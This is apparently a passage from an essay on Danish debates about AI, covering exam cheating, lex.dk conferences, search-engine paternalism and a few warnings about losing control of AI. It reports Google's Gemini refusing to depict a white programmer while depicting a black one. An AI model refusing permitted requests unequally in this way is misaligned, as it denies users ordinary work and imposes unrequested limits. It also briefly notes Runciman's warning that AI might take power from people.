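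A written exam in a hall without internet meets both conditions. In March 2023, the Technical University of Denmark decided to hold some exams without internet or computers, according to the University Post, the University of Copenhagen's newspaper. In the example, such an exam restores the difference in effort. A weak student could still use a chatbot as a tutor and learn in 80 hours what used to take 150. That would make the exam worth passing, but the student would then know the subject. Oral exams are valid too, though 20 minutes with two examiners takes 40 minutes of staff time per student. Neither kind of exam can replace a thesis or a large programming project, where the point is to work on something for months. Husfeldt's two conditions are hard to meet for such work, and he does not say how to meet them.

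Some people hoped to catch the cheats instead. Rie Snekkerup of the University of Copenhagen told the University Post that this was difficult but possible, and that a handful of cases had turned up in the winter exams, including a paper that cited nonexistent sources. This kind of detection only works as long as chatbots make such mistakes. Husfeldt's warning about take-home work has held up well. According to Omnibus' *Exams and AI*, Carsten Bergenholtz of Aarhus University now advises against classic take-home exams, because chatbots that failed exam assignments a few years earlier can produce answers worthy of top grades. The mathematician Niels Lauritzen, also at Aarhus, had allowed generative AI at exams since late 2022. In *AU's GAI recommendations are a year old*, Lauritzen doubts that this is still a good idea, since the latest models solve the tasks with flawless references to the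 syllabus.

An expert group for the Danish education ministry, chaired by Birgitte Vedersø, recommended in 2024 that school pupils take tests both with and without digital aids. The group wanted schools to worry less about cheating and more about learning. Vedersø had presented the group's thinking at the second lex.dk conference in April that year, and lex.dk's white paper, *Sådan styrer techgiganterne og kunstig intelligens din adgang til viden på nettet* (2024) ("How the tech giants and AI control your access to knowledge online"), includes the recommendations.

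### The other speakers in 2023

Ole Winther, who holds chairs at the University of Copenhagen and the Technical University of Denmark, also spoke at the first conference. He explained that a language model trained only on text will produce anything, including instructions for building a bomb, so engineers hire people to rank its answers and train it towards the answers those people prefer. He expected people to use stronger AI for manipulation and wanted rules for the internet and social media. He also wanted screens removed from primary and lower secondary schools, and AI tutors that could help pupils at any hour.

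Rose Luckin of University College London urged schools and universities to rebuild their assessment around the ability to learn, and argued that politicians' ignorance of AI gives tech companies power. The philosopher Vincent Hendricks was closer to Husfeldt in wanting students to work hard, and described logic classes at the University of Copenhagen with chalk, paper and no ChatGPT. But Hendricks thought ChatGPT could compete with people on theory but not on skills, and Husfeldt's story about programmers contradicts this. The media analyst Camilla Mehlsen advised people to get good at what is hardest for machines, such as imagination and empathy, whereas Husfeldt listed creativity among the things the machine could already deliver.

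In lex.dk's introduction, its editor-in-chief, Erik Henz Kjeldsen, said that ChatGPT is not intelligent at all and called it a probability algorithm that skilfully calculates the next word. Husfeldt could accept this description and still worry about exams, because a teacher grades the written text and will give credit for reflection if the text seems reflective.

Kjeldsen also condensed the speakers' advice into three recommendations:

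1. Schools must strengthen pupils' understanding of technology.
2. Citizens must have free and unhindered access to trustworthy knowledge.
3. Society must regulate the tech giants' dominance and the use of AI, just as it would never allow a new medicine without approving it.

The list does not include Husfeldt's demand for tougher requirements and valid exams. It does include access to trustworthy knowledge, which lex.dk depends on public money to provide. The comparison with medicine leads only to a recommendation that society should "take a position" on new technology. It could have been radical, because a drug company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it.

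The white paper is mostly about false information, cheating, lost jobs and the power of large companies, and hardly discusses catastrophic risk. The introduction mentions developers who had quit their jobs or signed letters asking for a pause, but adds in a parenthesis that a pause would not happen because the competition was too fierce and too much money was involved. In 2015 Husfeldt had given the same reason why companies and armies would not stop, though he saw it as part of what made a superintelligence dangerous. Thomas Höppner, a German lawyer who wanted stricter EU law, came closest to discussing physical danger when he quoted warnings about cyberattacks and harm to children. None of the summaries discusses people losing control of AI.

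### Search engines and the open society

Husfeldt's later public appearances dealt less with exams. In November 2023 he was on the programme for Ingeniøren's panel *Generative AI* (2023) at the Digital Tech Summit, where people from business, education and the creative industries were to ask questions by video. In April 2024 he spoke in Copenhagen again, at lex.dk's second conference, about how search engines decide what people see.

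He tells this as a history of what counts as a good search result. Early engines such as AltaVista were built to find as many pages as possible and listed them in no particular order. Google ranked pages by quality but gave everyone the same results for the same search. From about 2001, engines began to show what was relevant to each user, so a search for "Paris Hilton" might lead a teenager to the celebrity and a businessman to a hotel. This required collecting data about everyone. Husfeldt argues that engines have now begun to choose results for the user's own good, as judged by the engines or their owners, which he calls paternalism.

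His evidence is Google's AI Gemini, which early in 2024 refused to make a picture of a white computer programmer but readily made one of a black programmer. According to lex.dk's summary, he regards this as an ideologically motivated social truth that departs from the facts. The example shows unequal treatment more clearly than untruth, since an invented picture of a programmer is not a factual claim. Google also soon paused Gemini's pictures of people and admitted the mistake. But his more general point still holds. A company that can steer the answers of a machine used by millions can also do so less clumsily, and then nobody will notice. At worst, he says, the machine will try to improve our text as we write it and steer it in a direction we did not intend. This is a milder version of his 2019 worry about surveillance, where the danger also came from people who use the technology to impose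 their values.

Husfeldt was more sceptical of the popular fear of filter bubbles, in which people see only what matches their interests. Researchers have studied them quite a lot, but he says they have never really demonstrated a measurable effect. Mads Bramsen, who heads a government centre on social media and democracy, told the same conference that six in ten Danes surveyed considered it a democratic problem that algorithms choose what they see.

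At the third conference, in April 2025, Husfeldt spoke on "The open society and its digital enemies", after Karl Popper's 1945 book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. According to lex.dk's *Troværdig viden i en AI-tidsalder* (2025) ("Trustworthy knowledge in an age of AI"), he argued that knowledge in an open society is always provisional, that it is dangerous to believe digital technology can sort true from false for us, and that what matters is how we discover and correct mistakes and how we get rid of bad leaders. Computers can sort true from false in mathematics by checking proofs, but most of what citizens argue about has no axioms, and there his point holds. His argument was slightly awkward at this conference, because lex.dk also presented its plans there for a chatbot that would give Danes correct answers.

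No known Danish statement of his from 2023 or later revises what he said about runaway AI in 2019.

### What other Danish academics feared

Mikkel Flyverbom of Copenhagen Business School, who in 2019 had questioned whether demands for transparency solve anything, spoke at the same two conferences. By 2024 he was recommending transparency himself, along with democratic control of the providers, rules for how they select content, and access for researchers. He feared that convincing fakes would make people distrust all information, until they no longer shared a picture of reality. Rules for selecting content could lead to the paternalism Husfeldt complained of, with the state in place of Google, but outside researchers with access to the systems would have a better chance of detecting it. In 2025 Flyverbom, by then chair of the government's expert group on tech giants, went further and called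 for Denmark and Europe to build alternatives to the American platforms and treat digital services as critical infrastructure, like roads and water.

In 2024, David Runciman, a professor visiting from Cambridge, gave the strongest warning at these conferences about losing control. He said that search engines had moved power from citizens to tech giants, and that AI might move it on to the machines, which would end democracy.

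Danish newspapers offered a wider range of opinion, as shown by the headlines in *P1 in the Media*, the press list of the Pioneer Centre for AI, a national research centre. In May 2023, a professor told *Berlingske* that the worst scenario for AI was not robots with weapons. Five days later, five professors warned in *Politiken* that AI would steal our intimacies. In October, a professor assured TV2's readers that AI would improve the world, not end it, and in November a researcher told *Berlingske* that regulating AI carried great risks of its own.

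The government has sounded closer to the optimists. The minister for higher education and science titled a speech to a European summit on AI in science *Understand more, fear less* (Egelund 2025), borrowing from Marie Curie, who said that nothing in life is to be feared.
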